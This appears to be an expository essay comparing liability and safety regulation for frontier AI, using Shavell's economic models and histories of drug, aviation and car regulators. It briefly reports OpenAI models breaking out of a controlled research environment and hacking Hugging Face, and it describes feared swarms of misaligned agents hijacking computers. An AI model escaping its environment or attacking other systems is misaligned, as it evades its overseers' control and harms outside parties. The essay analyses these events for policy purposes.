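# Public safety regulators for powerful new technologies, and their costs in delay and capture

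## What a safety regulator does and what people dispute about it

A safety regulator is a public body with legal power to set, check and enforce safety requirements on an industry. The United States has one for medicines, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and one for aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but no equivalent for artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for AI regulation patterned on the FAA in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with government power to block the release of a dangerous model. Critics call this request regulatory capture, meaning that an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The most prominent critic is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers.

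Amodei published further proposals at the end of November, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described their reception outside Anthropic as chilly. But VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that, on the same day, two founders of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI may become, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea of a global pact to keep humans in control. These calls for limits still fall well short of support for an agency like the FAA.

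### The five tools

Regulators have five basic tools: setting standards, approving products before sale, inspecting, investigating accidents, and recalling products or fining their makers. Many agencies have only some of these, and much of the dispute over regulating AI is only about approval before sale.

A standard is a written requirement that a product has to meet. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires the slats of a baby's crib to be no more than 2 3/8 inches (6 centimetres) apart, so that an infant's body cannot slip between them and get stuck. Anyone can check this with a ruler. But standards can come late. Safety+Health's *Tougher crib regulations now in effect* links drop-side cribs, which have a side rail that slides down, to at least 32 infant deaths since 2000, and the rule against them came into force only in June 2011. Standards also need updating. UL Solutions'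 *Juvenile Products* (2026) reports that the CPSC revised its crib rule in May 2026 by adopting the latest specification from ASTM, a private standards organisation, so the text of a public rule may come from outside government.

An approval requirement bars anyone from selling or releasing a product until a regulator has judged it acceptable. The FDA requires approval for new drugs, whose makers must first prove that they are safe and effective. Microwave ovens only have to meet a performance standard, and cosmetics generally need no prior approval. The agency attributes these differences to the laws it enforces and to how much risk each kind of product carries. Its reviewers weigh a drug's benefits against its risks and accept more risk when the disease is life-threatening. They can err by approving a dangerous product or by delaying one that is safe and useful.

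Inspectors check what a company does from day to day. The US Department of Agriculture has thousands of them in meat, poultry and egg plants, according to *Inspection*, from its Food Safety and Inspection Service. The Congressional Research Service's *Meat and Poultry Inspection* (2010) reports that nearly every slaughter plant has an inspector present at all times, and that people have argued for decades over whether a system from the early 1900s has kept up with the industry. The closest equivalent in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with much the same access as an employee. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun to host some voluntarily.

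The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot impose those changes because it has no authority to regulate, according to the transport research magazine TR News. Separating investigation from regulation makes sense because a crash may turn out to be the result of a bad decision by the regulator, the FAA, and officials who investigated their own approvals would have a motive to blame something else.

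Recalls and fines deal with products already on the market. The Consumer Federation of America (2010), an advocacy group, reported that 10 million cribs had been recalled since 2007. A recall never recovers every crib, which is presumably why CPSC's *Full Size Baby Cribs* still urges resellers to search the recall list and tells retailers to destroy older cribs that lack written proof of compliance. A fine makes breaking the rule expensive but leaves the product in place. Recall works well for an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off, but it hardly works once people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because nobody can get the copies back.

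### Control before harm and liability after it

Standards, approval and inspection all apply before anyone is injured. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, which courts enforce. The prospect of a lawsuit may well make a company more careful, so liability can prevent harm too. But under liability by itself, no official checks the product beforehand, and the company alone decides how much care is enough.

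Sacks would rely on liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary, and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. In a Bloomberg interview, relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), Sacks agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies that release unsafe technology could face civil and even criminal cases.

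Constantin presents Europe as having made the same choice, because the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. But the EU also has its AI Act, which places duties on developers before any harm occurs, so European law combines the two approaches. A legislature can decide separately whether a regulator's approval should protect a company from later lawsuits.

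### Three kinds of independence

Almost everyone in this debate says that the checking of AI should be independent, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Independence can mean independence from the industry. An official who hopes for a job at a company, or an auditor who depends on its fees, has a reason to go easy on it. Sacks shares this concern. According to 凤凰网, he called transparency and audit standards a good idea provided that the auditors had no cosy arrangements with any AI company, and Constantin reports that he has questioned the independence of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He and Amodei therefore agree more about whether AI companies should be checked than about who should check them.

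Independence can also mean independence from elected politicians. The meat inspectors work for a department whose secretary the president can fire, whereas Congress set up the NTSB as an independent agency. The difference would matter for AI, because a president could use the power to block a product to punish a company he or she dislikes. Amodei wants any such power to include protection against political favouritism. Trump has said that the country needs only a strong president. But an agency that politicians can't control is also harder for voters to influence.

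The last kind of independence, from the developer's own test results, is easier to overlook. FDA staff review laboratory, animal and human studies that the companies have carried out, rather than testing products themselves. An agency could therefore employ nobody with ties to industry, answer to no politician, and still know only what it learns from the manufacturer's data. A meat inspector on the slaughter line is more independent in this respect than a drug reviewer, because the inspector examines the product directly.

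### Which models, and which harms

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. A model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next, which is awkward for legislators because companies need to know in advance whether a rule covers them. The usual solution is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative framework, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and adds a test of company size: more than $500 million in AI-related revenue, or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development.

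A fixed number like this is only a proxy for capability, so as training runs grow, more and more models will cross the line without being anywhere near the best. When Amodei and two other AI leaders proposed oversight bodies in the summer of 2026, all three wanted to target a small class of very powerful models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), though they disagreed over whether government alone should have the final say. Another worry is that the line leaves out too much. *Behind the Curtain* notes that safety advocates have long been concerned about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

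A model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or its developers might lose control of it, so that it acts in ways they did not intend and cannot readily stop. Amodei argues that the size of all three risks depends on which safeguards developers install, how carefully they train a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a regulator could address the risks by regulating those choices.

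### The argument for an agency

The case for a safety regulator for frontier AI has four premises.

1. Frontier AI models can cause serious harm.
2. Companies will not prevent enough of that harm by themselves, even with the threat of lawsuits.
3. A safety regulator can prevent more of it.
4. The benefit of doing so exceeds the cost.

The argument needs all four, so a critic has to defeat only one.

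People who call the whole alarm exaggerated are disputing Premise 1. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that the alarm was becoming a panic. Rozen (2026), in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*, reported that Sacks blamed advocacy campaigns and media coverage, and that Trump had called the AI executives' appeals for federal regulation a "hoax". The claim of exaggeration is hard to sustain for cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. That episode, which Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, was also a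 small loss of control. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct, and even Amodei wrote in June only that such risks "may soon follow".

Sacks disputes premise 2 by appealing to liability and corporate responsibility. As examples of restraint, he can cite OpenAI's two-week pause in parts of its training after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model. But Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), though unsympathetic to Amodei, agreed emphatically in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

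The recall of 10 million cribs is a small piece of evidence against relying on manufacturers to restrain themselves. Most of the cribs had met the industry's own weak standards, as the Consumer Federation of America pointed out, and their makers had faced the possibility of lawsuits all along. The case also looks bad for regulators, because federal safety requirements for full-size cribs had been in effect since 1974, yet the drop-side design became illegal only after more than a decade of deaths.

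Premise 3 faces several different objections, one of which is that regulators know too little. Amodei concedes what he calls the Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He also concedes the Collingridge dilemma, that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He answers that these were good reasons to wait in 2023 and 2024, but that the risks have since become clear. Even if regulators know which harms to fear, they still need ways to measure them, and an AI regulator would start work without anything like the crib inspector's ruler. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, found that the proposal's least developed parts were the measurement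 methods, the thresholds and the institutions to do the assessing, and that most of these did not yet exist.

Capture is another objection to premise 3, since an agency that serves the industry will prevent less harm than its founders hoped. People who want strict regulation raise this objection, as do people who want none. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no rules are necessary, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Neither disputes the danger, but both question who should design the remedy.

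Sacks's version of the capture charge bears more on premise 4. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but start-ups cannot, so the rules would become a barrier to entry. Amodei replies that Anthropic has favoured rules with exemptions for smaller companies. Sacks also expects an agency to be slow. In Kahn's account, he calls it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He predicts long queues of models and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. The point about China also counts against premise 3, because an American agency would have little control over a model trained and released there.

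Kahn is unpersuaded. He points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The Chinese example is weak, since a labelling rule need not delay a release. The restaurant example is better, but it supports only some of the five tools, because a health inspector visits the kitchen without having to approve each new dish before it goes on the menu. Queues come from approval requirements in particular, so a legislature worried about them could still give AI its own standards, resident inspectors or accident investigators.

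## Why companies left alone may spend too little on safety

Premise 2 of the case for an agency was that companies will not prevent enough harm by themselves. This can be true even if their managers are not reckless. A manager who compares the cost of a precaution with what an accident would cost the company will leave out damage to strangers, which economists call an externality.

Customers have more protection than strangers, because they can refuse to buy. As the Harvard economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Accidents* (2008), if customers knew exactly how risky each product was, they would pay less for the risky ones, and manufacturers would have enough reason to take care even if nobody could sue. In practice, buyers know much less. A firm that licenses an AI model soon learns whether it writes good code, but cannot easily tell whether it would help a criminal attack a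 hospital. The firm also has little reason to pay extra for a model that wouldn't, because the harm would fall on the hospital.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces do much more to prevent accidents that injure a company's own customers than those that injure outsiders. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would mostly injure outsiders.

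Competition further weakens companies' incentive to spend on safety. Trout describes frontier developers as running an existential race for market share, which distorts how they divide their research budgets. Safety research has large upfront costs, and rivals can use published results for free, so the company that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in these filings, so the warning does not prove that Anthropic has lost business because of testing.

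### What the company stands to lose

Liability is meant to correct the manager's sums by making the company pay for the harm it does. Shavell asked when it succeeds in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. He compared liability with regulation on four factors:

- whether private parties or the public authority know more about the risk
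- whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full
- whether anyone would sue
- what each system costs to administer

He concluded that societies already divide the work fairly sensibly, leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious health and environmental hazards directly.

The formula for the second factor, ability to pay, comes from a companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm an accident would do. Society wants the x that minimises

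x + p(x)H

A company that had to pay for all the harm would minimise the same sum. But a company whose assets A are smaller than H cannot lose more than A, so it minimises

x + p(x)A

Suppose that spending $1 billion a year cuts the yearly chance of a $200 billion accident from 2% to 0.5%, and that the developer has $40 billion at stake.

| Expected yearly cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
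|---|---|---|
| To society | 2% × $200bn = $4bn | $1bn + 0.5% × $200bn = $2bn |
| To the company | 2% × $40bn = $0.8bn | $1bn + 0.5% × $40bn = $1.2bn |

The precaution costs $1 billion and reduces society's expected losses by $3 billion. It reduces the company's own expected losses by only $0.6 billion, so the company declines to take it. The company would need about $67 billion at stake to break even on the precaution.

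The percentages are invented, but $200 billion is in line with what Amodei fears. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The leading developers are worth much more than $67 billion, so none of them would refuse this particular precaution. This limits the argument to very large accidents. But if every sum in the example were ten times larger, a company with $400 billion at stake would refuse to spend $10 billion a year on preventing a $2 trillion accident.

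The table assumes strict liability. Under the more common negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, so taking enough care eliminates its expected liability. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that limited assets are therefore less of a problem under negligence. In the example, the precaution would save the company $0.8 billion rather than $0.6 billion. The stake needed to justify the precaution would fall from $67 billion to $50 billion, so the company with $40 billion would still decline it.

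### Reputation and the race to the top

A company that causes a disaster also loses customers, but if the $40 billion is the company's whole value, it already includes the value of its reputation. Competitors would also suffer some of the reputational damage, so each company has too little reason to protect the reputation they share. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, to hurt the entire industry's reputation.

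Amodei has a more hopeful account of competition, which he calls the "race to the top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This could work in the example, because the company falls only $0.4 billion a year short of breaking even, and easier hiring and some extra sales might make up the difference. They would be less likely to cover the gap if the precaution cost $2.5 billion, which would still be worthwhile for society but would leave the company $1.9 billion short. Recruits and customers can also reward only what they can see. They may notice that a company publishes its risk reports, but they can't see whether the chance of an accident has fallen to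 0.5%.

The evidence for the race to the top is mostly Amodei's own testimony, and he has an interest in the strategy looking good. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If that is true, the company does not simply minimise x + p(x)A. But he admits that his approach involves a tension, because a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, and staying ahead speeds up the whole field. His request for legislation suggests that he does not expect Anthropic's example alone to be enough.

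### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require every developer to buy insurance against the full $200 billion. A fair premium, equal to the expected harm, would be $4 billion a year without the precaution and $1 billion with it. Spending $1 billion on the precaution would then save the company $3 billion in premiums, the same amount it would save society in expected harm. The company would not buy this policy voluntarily, because $4 billion is five times the loss it expects to bear itself.

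All this depends on whether the insurer can check that the company has taken the precaution. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear utility whose insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators. The premium is then the same however well they are trained, and full cover means the utility bears none of the liability for an accident, so compulsory insurance makes it less careful than it would be uninsured. In the AI example, a fully insured developer whose insurer could not check would turn down the precaution even if its price were halved to $0.5 billion, which an uninsured developer would pay.

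Insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk from their policies, Jergler (2026) reported in August in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a market for AI insurance, mainly so that more businesses will adopt the technology. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that losses from the worst accidents could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

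Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, agrees that the market will not solve this by itself. He proposes requiring a few major developers to carry insurance, for catastrophes only, from a specialised insurer. Ideally the developers would own the insurer as a mutual, and the law would bar them from using their own insurance subsidiaries instead. The members of a mutual would at least have a reason to watch one another, since they would share the losses. But the insurer would have to look closely at how each developer trains and tests its models, which is much of what a public inspector would do, and private inspectors have conflicts of interest too.

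A simpler rule would let only companies with enough assets build frontier models. Shavell (2004) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance As Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* that such requirements can wrongly keep out parties with few assets. A $200 billion minimum would be a far higher barrier to entry than the paperwork Sacks complains about.

### Stronger liability

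Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the core problem of frontier AI. He thinks lawsuits should do more than fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he would combine strict liability with punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

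Punitive damages after the $200 billion accident would be useless, because the company could not pay even the ordinary damages. Weil therefore proposes that courts impose them after near misses, when the harm is small but the same kind of failure could have caused a catastrophe. If near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes, and the precaution reduces both in the same proportion, damages of $20 billion for each near miss would give the company the same incentive as full payment for the catastrophe. A company with $40 billion could afford them.

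The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models looks like a candidate for punitive damages. Amodei says that it did minimal economic damage, but that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have been catastrophic. A court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and judges might well be reluctant to use punitive damages in this new way. Weil concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that the method fails for disasters that come without warning shots.

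Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that stricter liability could also hurt the people it is supposed to protect, because their cost of insuring against injury could rise by more than the extra safety is worth to them. The threat of prison, which Sacks has accepted in principle, avoids the problem of limited assets because managers can be jailed however little money the company has, but prosecutors must prove a crime.

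### Suits, running costs and Hayek's objection

How likely victims are to sue depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic paid a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers. The copyright holders knew what they owned and whom to sue, and Anthropic could pay. But a hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never find out whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one.

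Shavell's full formula includes the probability of a suit, q. The company minimises x + p(x) × q × min{H, A}, where min{H, A} is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. Even a company that could pay the whole $200 billion would decline the precaution in the example if q were below one third. The chance of avoiding a suit favours regulation more for anonymous misuse than for cases where a developer's own model escapes and leaves a trail. In the extreme case of human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s reputation*, reports that Anthropic warns investors of "existential risks to humanity".

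Administrative cost favours liability, though only weakly here. Courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check even careful companies year after year. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives, and with only a handful of frontier developers to check, a regulator's costs should be tolerable. An agency that cost $500 million a year would use up a quarter of the $2 billion net gain in the example. Delay could cost far more, but it is not an administrative cost.

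Knowledge is the factor that most clearly favours liability. Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that much useful knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot and never reaches a central authority. Similarly, the regulator in Shavell's model cannot tell how much harm each company might do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Suppose that a second developer's worst accident would cost only $20 billion. The $1 billion precaution would be a waste there, because it would prevent just $0.3 billion of expected harm. A regulator that knew only the average harm, $110 billion, would require the precaution of both companies. Under liability, the second developer, which could pay for its own accident, would rightly decline to take it.

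Frontier developers can misjudge the risk of their models, even though they certainly know more than any official about how they train them. OpenAI did not expect its models to break out and attack another company, and Trout thinks that overconfidence is common in young industries full of venture-backed start-ups. Shavell also considers a case in which the regulator knows something about the danger that the companies do not, and can correct them if they underestimate it. A government might know more than developers about biological weapons, because it holds secrets about them, or about accidents, if every developer had to report them. So Hayek's objection is stronger against officials who prescribe how to train a model than against those who require a company to test it and disclose the results.

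Shavell's answer to the regulator's ignorance is to combine regulation with liability. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would alone, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. However, when a company has very few assets or is very unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing, and the regulator has to set the full standard. This is probably the case for the largest AI catastrophes, while lawsuits can play a larger role for smaller harms with identifiable victims.

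Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes, and that the resulting uncertainty discourages companies from entering a market or innovating. They argue that safety standards can encourage useful activity if compliance reduces or removes a company's liability. Sacks objects to this arrangement when he complains of approval superseding product liability. It would be risky for frontier AI, because a company would then pay little or nothing for any harm that the regulator failed to foresee.

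## How disasters produced the drug, aviation and car safety agencies, and what they achieved

Premise 3 of the case for an agency is that a safety regulator can prevent harm that companies and courts do not. Three American regulators have records long enough to test this claim: the FDA for drugs, the FAA for aircraft, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for cars.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

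In 1937 American law did not require companies to test new drugs for safety. That June a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, and the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous. Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that a few animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have shown that it was. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people that September and October, many of them children with sore throats.

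Massengill had strong commercial reasons not to poison its customers, so the disaster happened more because the company didn't know its drug was toxic than because it had bad incentives. Its owner said afterwards, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part."

The FDA put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search for the remaining bottles, and recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. Those 6 gallons killed more than 100 people, so at that rate the rest might have killed about 4,000 more. The legal basis for the seizures was thin. Selling a poisonous drug was legal, so the agency charged the company with misbranding, because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol. According to Ballentine, the FDA could not have acted at all if Massengill had called it a "solution".

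By then, a bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stalled in Congress for years. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner, pointed out that other new drugs had already blinded and killed people, but those cases had come one at a time and had not moved Congress to act. According to the FDA's own history, public outcry over the elixir got the bill passed and reshaped its drug provisions. President Roosevelt signed it as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. The act required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

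That law was still in force in 1960, when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide. Doctors in dozens of countries were prescribing it as a sedative and for morning sickness, and Germans could buy it over the counter. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. She thought the clinical evidence consisted largely of testimonials from doctors.

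Kelsey had 60 days to respond, or thalidomide would go on sale automatically. A request for more information could restart the 60 days, and WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) reports that this happened several times. Merrell complained about the delay. Early in 1961 Kelsey read in the *British Medical Journal* that some long-term users had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful and sometimes permanent tingling in the hands and feet. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), this did not seem to her like a side effect of a simple sleeping pill. By late 1961 it was clear that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application. The drug harmed thousands of babies, most of them abroad. Some American women also took it, because Merrell had distributed it in trials.

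Accounts differ on how much power Kelsey had. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says she could refuse the application only by proving the drug unsafe, while the FDA says the law required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety. The FDA's version fits the events better, because Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market for about a year, mostly because Merrell's evidence was poor. Still, a drug was approved automatically if the reviewer missed the deadline, so an overworked reviewer could approve one by accident. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Kelsey recalled that this had happened at least once. The magazine adds that thalidomide was only her second application, so she had no backlog.

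Congress reacted in 1962 by passing another pending bill, the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide with a power that the FDA had held since 1938, although people often cite the drug as the reason for the modern approval system. "The law did work in this case," the FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013). The best-known amendment required manufacturers to prove that a drug works, which made reviews longer. It would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The amendments also ended automatic approval, which did address a weakness that the case had exposed.

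### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. According to the FAA's historical chronology (2022), both were flying under visual flight rules, which leave pilots to look out for other aircraft. The agency's page on the accident, *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, describes it as a major factor in the creation of the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was first named.

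The collision was not the only factor. Four months before it, President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to plan the country's aviation facilities. Curtis's report of May 1957 proposed an independent aviation agency by 1959. Congress moved quickly only after two more collisions between military and civilian aircraft, within a month of each other, in the spring of 1958. *Air Law*, a 1958 law review note, argues that these crashes showed the need for unified control of air traffic. Eisenhower asked for legislation on 13 June and signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August.

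The federal government had regulated aviation since 1926, so the Act strengthened and reorganised an existing system. It left accident investigation with the Civil Aeronautics Board rather than giving it to the new agency, and the NTSB took over that work in 1967.

Learning from air crashes depends on keeping investigators separate from the regulator, the FAA, so that they are free to fault it. They examine the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records, then make recommendations, which the FAA can reject only in public. If the FAA agrees that a type of aircraft has a dangerous defect, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that owners inspect or repair their aircraft by a deadline, so one crash can lead to repairs on hundreds of other aircraft.

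People in aviation also learn from accidents that almost happened. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report incidents, including their own mistakes, to a confidential system that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA is a better recipient than the FAA because it has no power to punish anyone. It removes the names, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A pilot who misreads a confusing chart and narrowly avoids a mountain would otherwise have good reason to keep quiet, leaving the next crew with the same chart.

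### The car safety Act

No single crash led to the regulation of cars. About 38,700 people died on American roads in 1957, or roughly the death toll of the Grand Canyon collision every 30 hours. Public Purpose's *Annual US Street & Highway Fatalities* shows deaths rising from 38,091 in 1961 to 51,524 in 1966. People were driving more, but the death rate per mile was also higher in 1966. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published a book that blamed car makers for selling unsafe designs.

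Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and the first federal standards took effect in 1968. They included seat belts, steering columns that give way in a crash, and stronger door locks. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, without the government approval that the drug law requires. The government can order a recall if the cars do not meet them.

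### Why falling death rates are not enough

Flying has become very safe. A study of commercial air travel worldwide, co-authored by MIT professor Arnold Barnett and reported by MIT News, measured the number of passenger boardings per passenger death.

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
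| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The last period is the safest even though it includes both crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. But we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement is due to regulators. Engines, navigation and weather forecasting got better over the same decades, and airlines had their own reasons to want safer flights, since a crash destroys an expensive aircraft and frightens off customers. The figures also combine countries with strong and weak regulators.

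The problem is easier to see on the roads, where the data go back further. Between 1966 and 1980 the American death rate fell by 40%, from 5.55 to 3.35 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The whole drop cannot simply be credited to the 1966 Act. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put the average decline at 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, and there were no federal standards for the first half of that period. A steady 3% annual decline from 1966 would have brought the rate to 3.62 by 1980, which is most of the actual drop. This comparison is rough, because the 3% average includes the regulated years and the rate had stopped falling in the early 1960s.

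To do better, researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, meaning how many people would have died without the regulation.

### Counting the lives saved by car technology

NHTSA's main estimate of lives saved comes from *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015). The agency had published 82 evaluations of safety technologies since 1975. A typical one compared crashes of cars built just before and just after a model received a technology, and estimated how much the technology reduced the risk of death. Kahane then identified the technologies in each vehicle in the national records of fatal crashes, and calculated how many more people would have died without them.

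The number of lives saved by a single technology is simple to calculate. If it reduces the risk of death by a fraction e, and D people died despite having it, then D/(1 − e) people would have died without it. For example, if seat belts halve the risk and 100 people died while wearing one, 200 people would have died in the same crashes without belts, so the belts saved 100.

Kahane estimated that vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts accounted for 329,715 of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). The death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% over the period. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction to vehicle technology and a 57% reduction to everything else, including roads, medicine, drunk-driving laws and changes in who drives. The two effects multiply, leaving 19% of the original rate (0.44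 × 0.43).

By 1975 the overall road death rate had fallen 38% from its 1966 level, but Kahane's index of vehicle risk had fallen less than 10% since 1960, because many older cars were still on the road and few people wore their belts. Most of the early improvement came from baby boomers growing out of their most dangerous driving years, new interstate highways, and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour introduced because of an energy crisis. Judging the Act by the 1975 death rate would therefore give it far too much credit. Vehicle technology made its big contribution after 1984, when states began requiring people to wear the belts already in their cars.

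Kahane's total also includes equipment that manufacturers installed before a standard required it, and some that no standard ever required. It therefore measures the effect of the technology, which is larger than the effect of the regulator. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, tried to separate the two effects for 1968 to 2019.

| Trillions of 2019 dollars | Voluntary | Due to the standards |
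|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Benefit, including quality of life | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| Benefit, economic losses only | 1.4 | 2.3 |

By this estimate, manufacturers would have provided more than a third of the benefits without being required to. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the press release for the research, says the agency's standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths. That appears to be the total for all the safety technology, since Kahane's figure plus seven years at the 2012 rate comes to about 807,000.

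The split depends on a guess about what manufacturers would have done next. Peltzman (2007) argues in *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations* that unregulated progress often produces the intended benefits of a regulation, only more slowly and quietly. Maheshri and Winston give the example of air bags, which manufacturers were steadily installing before the government made them compulsory in 1998.

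### Peltzman and the riskier driver

Sam Peltzman, a University of Chicago economist, had made a more radical objection in 1975. He used data from before the standards to predict how many people would have died without them, compared the prediction with actual deaths, and found no benefit. Engineering studies at the time implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new devices, but Peltzman concluded that riskier driving had cancelled out virtually all of this gain. Drivers who feel safer may go faster, which makes crashes more common but less deadly for occupants, and leaves pedestrians worse off because the devices don't protect them.

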